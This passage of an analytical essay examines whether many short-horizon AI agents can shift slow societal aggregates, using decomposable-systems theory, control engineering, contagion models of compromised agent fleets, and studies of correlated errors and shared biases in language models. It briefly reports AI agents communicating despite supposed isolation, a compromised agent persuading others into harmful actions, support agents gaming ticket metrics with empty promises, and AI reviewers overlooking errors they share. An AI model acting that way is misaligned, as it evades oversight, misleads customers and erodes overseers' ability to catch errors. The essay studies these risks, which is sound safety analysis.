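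Their example is a building with two floors and two rooms on each. Someone installs an air conditioner to equalise the temperatures of two rooms on different floors but swaps the thermostats, so it pumps heat from the cooler room to the warmer one. With f = 0.5, s = 0.25, a = 0.354, b = 0.75 and c = 0.707, the condition holds for any ε below about 0.20. At half that limit, the floors behave as the simplified model predicts. At 2.5 times the limit, the building has several resting states, which the simplified model does not predict, and at five times the limit it is often unstable. The condition only guarantees good behaviour below the limit, so a system slightly above it may still behave well.

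This guarantee also limits the aggregation argument. If the slow system contracts, the effect of a single push on an aggregate fades, and only agents who keep pushing can hold the aggregate away from its old course. Conserved quantities are an exception. The building's total heat never changes by itself, so Bousquet and Slotine take it out of the equations and require contraction only of the temperature differences.

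Some disturbances spread by contagion instead of fading. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, models a fleet of AI agents in which one has been compromised. The problem passes along each dependency between agents with a fixed probability. Multiplying that probability by the average number of dependencies per agent gives β. If β is below 1, the problem reaches only a few agents, however large the fleet. If β is above 1, it can reach a share S of the fleet, where S = 1 − e^(−βS), which is about 80 per cent when β = 2.

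Dividing this fleet into ten isolated segments limits an outbreak with one starting point to about 8 per cent. This works only if the segments are completely isolated, because an outbreak that crosses even a very weak link can grow as large in the next segment as it did in the first. Weakening the link makes a crossing less likely but doesn't reduce its consequences. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that an attacker who starts in all ten segments at once still reaches the full 80 per cent.

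### Infrastructure that every block shares

A division into blocks can also fail because all the blocks depend on the same thing, as with consumption in Simon's economy. Suppose a builder adds an air duct to the two-room building. The duct holds as much heat as one cubicle and exchanges heat with each of the four cubicles at a rate of 0.05. The wall between the rooms is as thick as before, but the temperature gap between them now halves in about 13 steps instead of 346.

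AI systems may share a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own applications. Nagaraj and Lee treat this as a common exposure that adding more agents does not reduce. A fault in the model can affect agents at many companies at once, even if those agents never interact, so cutting the links between agents does not remove the exposure. Their numbers are only illustrative, and they call calibrating the framework to real deployment data its central open problem.

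Ando and Fisher's second theorem still applies to companies that share a model if the model affects every company but hardly any company affects the model. An analyst can then study each company with the model taken as given. This changes if the developer retrains the model on data from those companies, because a habit that spreads among one company's users can reach the others through the next version.

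Even with the duct, the occupants' heaters still warm the building. The duct makes the two rooms behave more like one, so the relevant aggregate becomes the temperature of the whole building, and each heater affects it sooner.

### Links that agents create

The theorem assumes P stays the same, but agents can change it by acting. Simon expected weak links between departments because people can hold only one conversation at a time. A company can run many copies of an AI system at once, each in its own conversation, so this limit matters much less. An agent that can send messages or write to shared files can also open channels the designers did not plan. In August 2026, METR reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

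Nagaraj and Lee represent such contact by a second network, which records which agents can show content to which others. A compromised agent can use it to persuade another agent to take a harmful action. Under certain conditions, the β of this network adds to the β of the technical one. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.5, neither network alone could sustain a large outbreak, but their sum is 1.3 and an outbreak can spread to about 42 per cent of the fleet. An engineer who checked only the technical dependencies would miss this risk.

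The strength of a link can also depend on circumstances. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that follow their peers more closely under stress. If each agent passes on a tenth of its peers' average behaviour, a push on all of them grows by about 11 per cent, but if each passes on half, the push doubles. Measurements from a calm period would then make the system look more decomposable than it is in a crisis. An analyst can re-estimate P periodically if links change slowly, but if they change faster than the blocks settle, no single set of aggregates is reliable over any period.

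### Without the walls

Where blocks fail in these ways, the theorem behind the aggregation argument no longer applies. Many short-horizon agents may still change the long run, perhaps by more than they would if the blocks held, but aggregates no longer reliably predict how. In a chaotic system, it may be impossible to tell even which direction the agents are pushing. Their effect would then not count as a shift, because shifting an aggregate means changing it predictably.

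The confinement claim also suffers, because a horizon is short only in comparison with the time that effects take to leave the block. Suppose an occupant plans 13 steps ahead. In the original two-room building, less than 3 per cent of the temperature gap between the rooms disappears in that time. With the duct, half of it disappears in the same 13 steps, so the occupant can plan to run a heater in one room to warm the other.

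Barak and Edelman's narrower claim that short-term systems cannot have the goal of taking over the world does not depend on weak links between domains, but concluding from it that these systems' effects will stay local does. A critic can fairly object that society is too interconnected for the Simon–Ando theorem to apply, but that interconnection also makes it harder to trust short horizons to keep an AI system's effects small.

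## How an action inside one block changes the long run

To cover outside actions, such as switching on a heater, the equation behind the Simon–Ando theorem needs one more term:

x(t+1) = P x(t) + u(t)

Here u(t) lists how much an agent adds to each variable during step t, with negative values for what it removes. This is enough to examine two premises of the aggregation argument together: that actions chosen for short-run goals change a block's aggregate, and that the change outlasts the agent's horizon.

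Because the system is linear, an action's effect does not depend on what else is happening. The temperatures at any time are those the building would have had without the agent, plus the remaining effect of each action. That effect develops just as a difference in starting temperature would, so warming a cubicle by 4 degrees at step 50 has the same later effect as starting the system at step 50 with that cubicle 4 degrees warmer.

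### Moving heat and adding heat

Suppose two people in the two-room building each want cubicle A1 to be 4 degrees warmer. One pumps heat in from A2, which cools by 4 degrees. The other runs an electric heater. The table shows the extra temperature each action causes.

| Steps after the action | Heat moved: A1 | Heat moved: A2 | Heat added: A1 | Heat added: A2 | Heat added: B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
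| 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 2.40 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 |
| 346 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The building's four temperature patterns explain why only the part of an action that changes the room's total heat lasts. The pumped heat is a mixture of the two patterns with eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.198, so about four fifths of it disappears at each step. The heater's 4 degrees contain all four patterns in equal amounts, including the one that never fades and the one that loses only 0.2 per cent per step.

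When a block's members are unequal, the long run depends on their weighted sum. *Applications Of Singular Perturbation Techniques to Control Problems* (Kokotovic, 1983), a survey of control methods for systems with fast and slow parts, gives an electrical example. A small resistance joins two capacitors, which store charge, and a much larger resistance joins them to an outside source. Their voltages even out quickly, and the aggregate is the average voltage weighted by how much charge each capacitor holds per volt. Suppose the first holds twice as much per volt as the second. Moving charge from the first to the second until the first drops by 1 volt raises the second by 2 volts. The plain average rises by half a volt, but the weighted average and the long-run voltage don't change.

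Kokotovic finds the weights by looking for the weighted sum that the fast processes inside a block leave unchanged. For masses joined by springs, this gives the centre of mass, which two of the masses cannot move by pulling on each other. For a Markov chain, it gives the probability of being in the block.

The same distinction applies to office work. Two support agents may each be trying to clear their own list of tickets by the end of the day. If one reorders its queue, it changes who waits but not the hours of work outstanding. If the other closes tickets by promising each customer a call from another team, it adds hours to the backlog.

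The theorem therefore supports the confinement claim for actions that rearrange a block and undermines it for actions that change the block's aggregate. A limit on planning horizon does not separate the two kinds, since both people in A1 wanted the same thing over the same period. If the two methods cost the same, someone who cares only about the next few steps will choose the heater, which is the action with the long-run effect. One step later, the heater's user still has 2.40 of the 4 degrees, while the pump's user has 0.80 because the pumped heat flows straight back.

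### Rearranging that never stops

Rearranging a block once has almost no long-run effect, but a permanent rearrangement can have a large one if some members of the block have stronger links to the outside than others. For example, in the building where heat leaks only between A1 and B1, at an exchange rate of 0.002, moving some heat from A2 to A1 once barely changes the gap between the rooms.

Now suppose the pump moves 1 degree's worth of heat from A2 to A1 at every step, forever. A1 stays 2.5 degrees warmer than A2, and heat slowly leaks into room B. After a few thousand steps, room A is on average 1.25 degrees colder than room B, although nobody has added or removed any heat. A weak leak can produce this difference because heat can return to room A only through the same weak leak. If the links between the rooms were evenly spread, as in the original building, the pump would not change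 the rooms' average temperatures.

The simplest system in Kokotovic's survey that shows this kind of influence has one slow variable, x, and one fast variable, z:

dx/dt = −x + z

ε dz/dt = −z + u

The input u acts directly only on z. Holding u at 1 brings z to 1 almost immediately, and x then rises towards 1 much more slowly. A brief input barely moves x. Kokotovic contrasts this with the reverse arrangement, in which the input acts on the slow variable and reaches the fast one only through it. Control over the fast variable then fades as the time scales move further apart. Acting persistently on fast variables is therefore an effective way to move slow ones, whether or not anyone intends it.

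Bousquet and Slotine qualify Simon's claim that blocks affect one another only in an aggregate way. They take "aggregate" to mean an average over time. The rest of the system responds to a variable's average over a short period, which is not necessarily the average over all the block's members. A cubicle that swings between hot and cold may therefore have no lasting effect, but one that someone keeps permanently hot may. This means fewer actions are safe. A rearrangement has little lasting effect if it is brief, reverses itself, or touches only variables that are all linked to the outside in the same way.

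### A constant push

An agent that acts repeatedly has to work against the aggregate's tendency to drift back. Let y be how far the aggregate is from where it would otherwise have been, and let b be the amount that the agent's behaviour adds to it in each step. With a restoring rate of r, this gives

y(t+1) = (1 − r) y(t) + b

The displacement stops growing when the system undoes as much in each step as the agent adds. That happens when r × y = b, so the final displacement is b/r. The remaining distance to that level shrinks by a factor of 1 − r per step. Starting from zero,

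y(t) = (b/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^t)

In the original two-room building, the gap between the room averages closes by 0.2 per cent per step, so r = 0.002. Suppose a small heater warms A1 by 0.002 degrees in each step. This adds b = 0.001 degrees per step to room A's average, and so to the gap. The gap eventually becomes 0.5 degrees wider than it would have been without the heater. After ten steps it is 0.0099 degrees wider, so a person who looks ten steps ahead sees about 2 per cent of the eventual effect. Half of the effect takes 346 steps to appear, and nine tenths takes about 1,150.

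A short horizon can change what an agent decides, even if the agent cares about the gap. Suppose each degree of extra gap does one unit of damage per step, and running the heater for one step is worth 0.1 units to the person in A1. One step of heating widens the gap by 0.001 degrees, and this extra width shrinks by 0.2% per step. The damage over all later steps adds up to 0.001/0.002, or 0.5 units, but only 0.0099 units of it occur in the first ten steps. An agent that counts all the damage leaves the heater off, while one that counts only ten steps of it runs the heater and makes the same choice at every later step. A short-horizon agent that cares about the right things may therefore still widen the gap if most of the harm comes after its horizon ends.

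### When the restoring rate is close to zero

The next table keeps the push at 0.001 per step and varies the restoring rate.

| Restoring rate r | Final displacement | Steps to reach half of it | Displacement after ten steps | Share visible after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.0020 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 7 | 0.0065 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 34 | 0.0091 | 18% |
| 0.002 | 0.5 | 346 | 0.0099 | 2% |
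| 0.0002 | 5 | 3,465 | 0.0100 | 0.2% |
| 0 | no limit | none | 0.0100 | none |

When the restoring rate is 0.02 or less, the displacement after ten steps is between 0.009 and 0.010, but the final displacement is at least 0.05 and has no upper limit. Neither the agent nor an evaluator who watches it for ten steps could use the size of the effect to tell these cases apart. They would need to watch for much longer, or know how earlier disturbances had faded.

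When r = 0, as it is for the building's total heat, the displacement is b × t. The small heater in A1 therefore affects two aggregates with different restoring rates. It widens the gap between the rooms by at most 0.5 degrees, but it raises the building's average temperature by 0.0005 degrees per step for as long as it runs. After 1,000 steps, the building is half a degree warmer.

However low the restoring rate, an agent that pushes for T steps can displace the aggregate by at most b × T, so the large values in the table need a push that lasts for a time comparable to 1/r. But a low restoring rate makes the displacement slow to fade. If the heater stops once the gap is 0.5 degrees wider, the extra gap takes 346 steps to fall to 0.25 degrees and about 1,950 steps to fall to 0.01. The rise in the building's average temperature never goes away. Switching off the agents ends the push, but restoring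 the old state soon requires a push in the other direction.

Better insulation between blocks can increase the displacement. The gap's restoring rate is twice the wall's exchange rate, so a wall that lets through half as much heat lowers r to 0.001. The same heater then widens the gap by 1 degree instead of 0.5. The thicker wall protects room B for longer, but more heat builds up in room A. An engineer who isolates a group of AI agents from the rest of a company faces the same trade-off for anything that builds up inside the group and has no other way out.

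### Fast controllers and slow controllers

Control engineers have long designed controllers for systems with fast and slow parts. A *controller* is anything that observes a system and acts on it to achieve a goal. Kokotovic's survey describes *composite control*, a method that splits the design into two easier problems. The engineer first assumes that the fast variables have already settled and finds the best control for the slow ones, then holds the slow variables fixed and finds the best way to remove the fast variables' deviations from their settled values. The controller applies the sum of the two controls. Under certain conditions, including that the fast variables can be controlled directly, it stabilises the full system when ε is small enough, and its performance approaches the best possible as ε goes to zero.

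One of his examples has a slow variable that returns to zero by itself, but weakly:

dx/dt = −¾x³ + z

ε dz/dt = −z + u

The cost to minimise is the total over time of x⁶ + ¾z² + ¼u². The slow problem gives a control of −½x³. The fast problem adds a correction that quickly brings z to the level the slow control requires, and together they give u = −x³ − z. Once z has settled, x returns to zero at a rate of 1¼x³. Suppose the engineer installs only the fast correction, u = −z. This solves the fast problem well, since z goes to zero just as quickly as before. But x returns only at its natural rate of ¾x³, because the control no longer responds to x.

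Long-distance flight, another of Kokotovic's examples, divides in a similar way. The goal is to minimize a combination of fuel and flying time. The slow part of the solution sets the aircraft's energy and altitude for the cruise and updates them as the aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. The faster parts handle the climb and the flight-path angle. An autopilot with only the fast parts could hold any altitude it was given, but it could not determine which altitude was sensible.

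The two-room building shows that fast control can do little for a slow variable. If a fan in each room raises the exchange rate between its cubicles from 0.4 to 0.49, differences inside a room shrink to 2 per cent of their size in a single step, instead of 20 per cent. The gap between the rooms still closes by only 0.2 per cent per step, so the small heater still widens it by 0.5 degrees. Because this gap changes slowly, a technician who measures it only once every 50 steps, and removes half of what the heater has added, keeps the added gap below 0.09 degrees.

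Similar methods exist for systems that move at random between states. Quadrat and Delebecque studied such systems in *Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions* (1981), and Kokotovic cites their earlier work on managing hydroelectric dams as an application. *Controlled Markov Chains with Weak and Strong Interactions*, which applies the approach to manufacturing, summarises one version of the method. It averages over the states in each group, as the theorem's smaller matrix does, solves the resulting control problem, and uses the solution to build a nearly optimal control for the original system. The smaller problem is again an approximation, because the process that records only the current group is generally not a Markov chain, though *Near-Optimal Mean-Variance Controls under Two-time-scale Formulations and Applications* (2014) notes that it approaches one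 as the groups become more separate. The building's model moves in discrete steps, and *Decomposition of Time Scales in Linear Systems and Markovian Decision Processes* develops a two-stage design that works for both discrete and continuous models.

Large systems often have many local controllers. In what Kokotovic calls "multimodeling", each controller uses a simplified model that describes its own block in detail, includes a slow core shared with the other controllers, and ignores the fast behaviour of the other blocks. Each controller's action has a fast part, which manages its own block, and a slow part, which helps manage the core. If the local controllers do both, no central controller is necessary. Short-horizon agents resemble local controllers without the slow part, so something else has to manage the core, such as the people and institutions around them.

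The promise of near-optimal control assumes that all the controllers are trying to reduce a single cost. Kokotovic reports that when each controller minimises its own cost given what the others do, the solution of the simplified problem can fail to approximate the solution of the full one. Limits on the size of the control can also prevent near-optimal results. In one example, the control must stay between −1 and 1 and the cost depends only on the final state. The usual method gives a cost of 0.05, although the best achievable cost goes to zero as ε does.

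These limits describe how well a fast and a slow controller perform together, so they do not justify a design that has only fast controllers. Engineers sometimes leave a slow variable uncontrolled because it returns to its normal value well enough on its own. This is also the best reason to think that short-horizon agents will do little harm.

### How strong the restoring forces are

A critic of the aggregation argument can say that other forces correct real aggregates when they drift. Competitors undercut a price that has crept too high, and auditors fix errors in accounts. If such forces are strong, any agent's small push will have a negligible long-run effect.

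The critic is right whenever r is greater than b/D, where D is the smallest displacement that matters, because the push never displaces the system by more than b/r. With b = 0.001 and D = 0.1, the system must undo more than 1 per cent of the displacement in each step for the push to be harmless. At r = 0.1 the displacement never exceeds 0.01, so the critic is clearly right. At r = 0.002 it grows to 0.5, which is five times D.

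Bousquet and Slotine prove a similar result for nonlinear systems, which gives the critic a guarantee. If a system contracts at rate β and a disturbance never exceeds size d, the long-run displacement is at most d/β times a constant that depends on how one measures distance. The simplified model of their building with the swapped thermostats contracts at a rate of at least 0.25 × ε, and the constant is 1. For ε = 0.1, a push of 0.001 per unit of time can therefore change the temperature difference between the floors by at most 0.04. The actual change is about 0.013, because the restoring force near the resting point is stronger than the guaranteed minimum.

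But a strong restoring force also makes an aggregate respond quickly. At r = 0.5, a push has almost its full effect within ten steps, soon enough for even a short-horizon agent to see it. If every aggregate in a system behaved like that, the system would settle soon after each disturbance and would not have the slow phase that the aggregation argument describes. The long third phase of the Simon–Ando theorem exists only because some differences between blocks fade very slowly. So if the critic accepts that a domain has slow aggregates, the critic cannot also claim that all of them recover quickly. However, in a middle range, around r = 0.02 to 0.1 in the building, an aggregate is much slower than the rooms and yet a small push cannot move it far.

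Anyone who knows how long past disturbances lasted can estimate r. If half of an earlier displacement remained after a year, r is about 0.0019 per day. An agent that looks ten days ahead then sees about 2 per cent of the eventual effect of its steady push.

A single value of r may not be enough, however, because a restoring force can change with the size of the displacement. In Kokotovic's example with the return rate of ¾x³, there is almost no restoring force near zero, but the force grows rapidly as x increases. A constant push of 0.001 moves x to 0.11, and a push eight times as strong only doubles that. A linear approximation around zero has r = 0, so it wrongly predicts unlimited drift. Chow and Kokotovic's *Near-Optimal Feedback Stabilization of a Class of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* develops a control method for systems like this one, whose stability can't be determined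 from a linear approximation.

The opposite case, in which a restoring force has a maximum capacity, is more worrying. Suppose a review team can correct up to 800 errors a week. If AI agents introduce 700 errors a week, the team corrects them all and the restoring force looks very strong. If they introduce 1,000, the backlog grows by 200 every week for as long as the agents keep working. Measurements taken at 700 errors a week would not reveal the limit, and the number of agents could be the only thing that had changed.

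## When the effects of many agents add up and when they cancel

The discussion so far has covered only one agent's effect on an aggregate. In a population, some agents raise the aggregate while others lower it, so the aggregation argument's third premise, that the changes many agents make add up, has to be tested separately. Whether the effects add up or cancel depends on how correlated they are and whether their mean differs from zero.

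### The average of many pushes

Suppose that N agents each push an aggregate by a random amount at every step. Each push has standard deviation s, which measures how far a typical push lies from the mean, and the pushes of any two agents have correlation ρ. At ρ = 1 two agents always deviate from the mean together, and at ρ = 0 one agent's deviation does not help predict the other's.

The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances in it. N agents contribute N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing this total by N² gives the variance of the average push:

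s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first does not. With s = 1, the standard deviation of the average push is:

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice between any two agents, but in a population of a million it makes the average push vary a hundred times as much as it would if the agents were independent.

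*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) applies this formula, which it calls classical, to the errors of large language models, the systems behind most AI agents. The model of errors in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) helps explain why there is a floor. Each error is the sum of a common part, weighted by √ρ, and an individual part, weighted by √(1 − ρ). Averaging removes the individual parts but leaves the common part at its full size. When ρ is 0.01, the common part's weight is √0.01, or 0.1.

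The same result gives an effective number of independent agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the average of a million agents varies about as much as the average of 100 independent ones.

Negative correlations lower the variance, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out for AI systems that judge other systems' answers. But since a variance cannot be negative, the average correlation among a million agents cannot fall below about minus one millionth. Even that is enough for the agents' effects to cancel completely, as when every agent has a rival whose push is always exactly opposite.

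The average push matters when each agent has a small share in the aggregate. If agents instead join a system that stays the same size, their total push matters. For a million independent pushes of size 1, each equally likely to go in either direction, the total has a standard deviation of 1,000. This is small compared with the million they would produce by all pushing the same way, but it can still be large for the system.

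### What time does to bias and noise

Correlation makes agents vary together, perhaps all upwards in one step and all downwards in the next. A common bias is instead a nonzero mean push, μ. Averaging over more agents shrinks the independent noise but leaves μ unchanged, so in a large population even a tiny bias exceeds the noise. If μ = 0.01 and a million independent agents have s = 1, the bias is ten times the standard deviation of the average push. The same bias is very hard to detect in a single agent, where an evaluator would need about 40,000 independent observations before it was twice the standard error.

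Slow aggregates add a second advantage. With a restoring rate of r, a constant push ends up multiplied by 1/r, which is 500 at r = 0.002. Fresh noise partly cancels itself from one step to the next. If its standard deviation is σ, the variance V of the displacement settles where each step adds as much as the system removes:

V = (1 − r)² V + σ²

This gives a standard deviation of σ/√(2r − r²), or about 16σ at r = 0.002. Pushes that last for a while before they change fall in between:

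| How long the average push lasts | Typical long-run displacement, as a multiple of the push |
|---|---|
| Fresh in every step | 16 |
| Half-life of 7 steps | 68 |
| Half-life of 69 steps | 204 |
| Half-life of 693 steps | 408 |
| Constant | 500 |

If the million agents instead have a correlation of 0.01, with fresh noise in every step, the shared noise in one step has a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the bias of 0.01. After about 100 steps, the bias has moved the aggregate as far as the noise typically has. In the long run, the bias moves it by 5 and the noise typically by 1.6. Someone who watched only a few steps would reasonably conclude that the bias did not matter.

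A constant bias has a larger advantage over fresh noise when the aggregate recovers more slowly. Over time, the bias's effect relative to the noise's increases by a factor of 32 at a recovery rate of r = 0.002, but by only 4.4 at r = 0.1 and 1.7 at r = 0.5. With no recovery (r = 0), the effect of the bias grows in proportion to time, while that of the noise grows only with the square root of time.

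### Common and individual shocks in economics

Economists face the same problem when they explain national figures by the behaviour of many households and firms. *Aggregation in large dynamic panels* (Pesaran and Chudik, 2014) analyses a linear system in which each unit may depend on the past values of every other unit. Some shocks are common factors that affect many units at once, and others are specific to individual units. As the number of units grows, the effect of the individual shocks on the average shrinks towards zero, provided that no unit has an outsized weight and these shocks depend only weakly on one another.

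Agents can coordinate a good deal and still be only weakly dependent. The sum of one agent's covariances with the others can grow like N^α, with α below 1, and the variance of the average will still shrink at least as fast as N^(α − 1). For example, suppose a million agents work in 1,000 teams of 1,000, where teammates always push identically and different teams are independent. If each agent's push has a standard deviation of 1, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03. This is about 32 times as large as it would be if all the agents were independent, but it still shrinks if both the number and the size of the teams keep growing.

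Pesaran and Chudik credit Clive Granger with showing in 1987 that common factors dominate aggregates. A variable that explains individual behaviour well may hardly matter for the total, and the reverse can hold. In the insulated building, a draught or a visitor might almost fully explain when one occupant switches on a heater, while a slight preference for warmth shared by all occupants explains the building's temperature. Studying agents one at a time could miss the cause of their joint effect.

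In their data, consumer price inflation in Germany, France and Italy tends to stay high or low for a long time. Explaining this required both differences in how quickly individual prices adjust and common factors that were themselves persistent.

Lippi and Zaffaroni's *Aggregation of Simple Linear Dynamics* (1998) shows that individual shocks do not always cancel. It examines units that each return to normal at their own rate. If enough of them return extremely slowly, individual shocks remain as important as common ones for the variance of the aggregate, however many units there are. The paper's estimates for major US economic series fall in the range where this happens. A constant bias also builds up most in the slowest units, so the result weakens the case for cancellation but not the effect of bias.

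### Where a common bias comes from

Agents that share an objective can share a bias even if they have nothing else in common. If many companies score their support agents on tickets closed by the end of the day, those agents will tend to close tickets by promising that another team will call, whichever models they run on. A shared short horizon can have a similar effect, because agents that all ignore later harms err in the same direction.

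Agents can also share **a model or training data**, which gives them the same habits. In Nagaraj and Lee's fleet model, adding agents does not reduce the common exposure, which corresponds to the ρ term in the variance formula.

A shared signal, such as a price, can make otherwise unrelated agents act together. If the signal moves up and down, it creates a common shock whose direction changes. It creates a common bias only if it stays wrong in one direction, as when a price leaves out a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer.

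The remaining source is **imitation**, through which a small initial lean can spread until nearly everyone shares it.

### Errors that models share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different developers make different mistakes. They took answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

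| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. This may mean models are converging as they improve. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models would be more likely to choose them.

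They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 pairs, and compared the ratings with human ones for a subset. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. At that level, any number of models would count as no more than about 1.5 independent ones. However, the human ratings may account for part of the correlation, because if a person rates a résumé too harshly, every model looks too generous on it.

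In two 2026 papers, different models also tended to make the same errors, though to different degrees. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models had an average error correlation of 0.285, which made them equivalent to 2.58 independent models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote among them was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

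These figures do not carry over directly to an aggregate, because all the models answered the same questions, while a million agents at work mostly handle different cases. Suppose each agent screens a different résumé and makes an error that is the sum of a general lean, a part specific to that résumé, and random variation. All the models may share the résumé-specific part, but it differs from one résumé to the next, so it averages out over the million, as does the random variation, and only the general lean remains. Errors that are highly correlated on shared questions can therefore be almost uncorrelated in practice, except when all the agents face the same question at once, as when they respond to the same news report.

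Evidence of the general lean is harder to find, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures it for rough estimates of unknown quantities. In one comparison, 10 of 15 models had a mean error different from zero. Averaging over the models did not reduce this bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of 3.9. The errors of different models on the same item had a correlation of 0.591, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the study found no clear sign that models from the same family were more alike. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's own mean, so the random part of the error does cancel. The study covers small models and one kind of task, so the bias may be larger or smaller in other settings.

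Shared errors can also weaken the forces that undo a push. Kim and colleagues had some models grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. If a company uses such a model to review its agents' work, the model is most likely to miss the errors it shares with the agents. The restoring rate for those errors is lower than the model's overall record as a reviewer suggests.

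### Similar answers to open questions

Many tasks have no right answer. On these, a bias common to many agents would appear as a shared preference among acceptable options. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarities between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same developer produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

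For comparison, responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard is far too easy to beat, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. In the original study's data, answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs compared in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes its comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

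The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant comparison, the river, and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of their own sample of 750 responses from 15 models, and in 90.2 per cent of the responses they re-examined from the original study. That is less diverse than two equal clusters would be, so there is still evidence of a shared preference despite the criticism.

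Whether the preference would shift anything depends on what people would have written without the models. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and if 80 per cent of human writers would also choose it, the models' preference has no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small comparison with human writers but did not use it because they suspected that language models had produced most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that includes people and found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did.

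If many agents act alike because of a common cause, one remedy may work on all of them. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to depart from what other models would write, the share of classifiable responses that used the most frequent idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and many more responses could not be classified.

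### Conventions among interacting agents

The studies of errors and metaphors used models that had no contact with one another. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested what contact adds by having groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. The agents saw only their own last five interactions, and nobody told them that they belonged to a group.

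Groups of all four models tested still settled on a single letter, and with three of the models this happened within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also settled on one letter. Once a group had agreed, it kept its convention indefinitely, so nothing pushed it back towards the earlier mix of letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. In two of the models, agents with no history showed no statistically significant preference among the ten letters, but groups of these agents did. Experiments with only two letters showed how this can happen. Agents began without a detectable preference, but by their third interaction they reacted unequally to histories that were identical except that the two letters were swapped. After one pair of failed rounds, an agent chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

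Each agent was already biased in how it responded to experience. Testing single agents without a history could not detect this bias because it measured only their first choices. A nonsignificant result also cannot rule out a weak initial preference.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, offer a less surprising explanation. The models may be reproducing what they read in training about how people play such games. When asked, most of the 14 models they tested recognised a coordination game and knew that one should repeat a successful choice. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that agents must still adapt to the choices they meet, and that recognising a game does not determine which symbol a group adopts. This dispute matters less for the aggregation argument, because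 shared training data is itself a source of common bias.

Group size affects whether bias or chance decides the outcome. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, models agents that shift their preferences towards labels they hear from others. With two labels, the chance that the favoured one wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

Here m is the number of labels in each message, h is the strength of the bias, and α is how far a listener moves towards each message. With m = 1, α = 0.5 and h = 0.01, an otherwise undecided speaker picks the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. That label wins 54 per cent of the time among 8 agents, 88 per cent among 100 and almost always among 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o, the winning label varied from run to run among 8 agents but was consistently the same among 800.

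Imitation is therefore more powerful than simple addition. A bias of a quarter of a percentage point shifts the average of independent agents by only a quarter of a point, but it can bring a whole group of imitators to one side. Small groups of imitators also reach agreement without any bias, but nobody can predict which side they will choose, so the result does not count as a shift.

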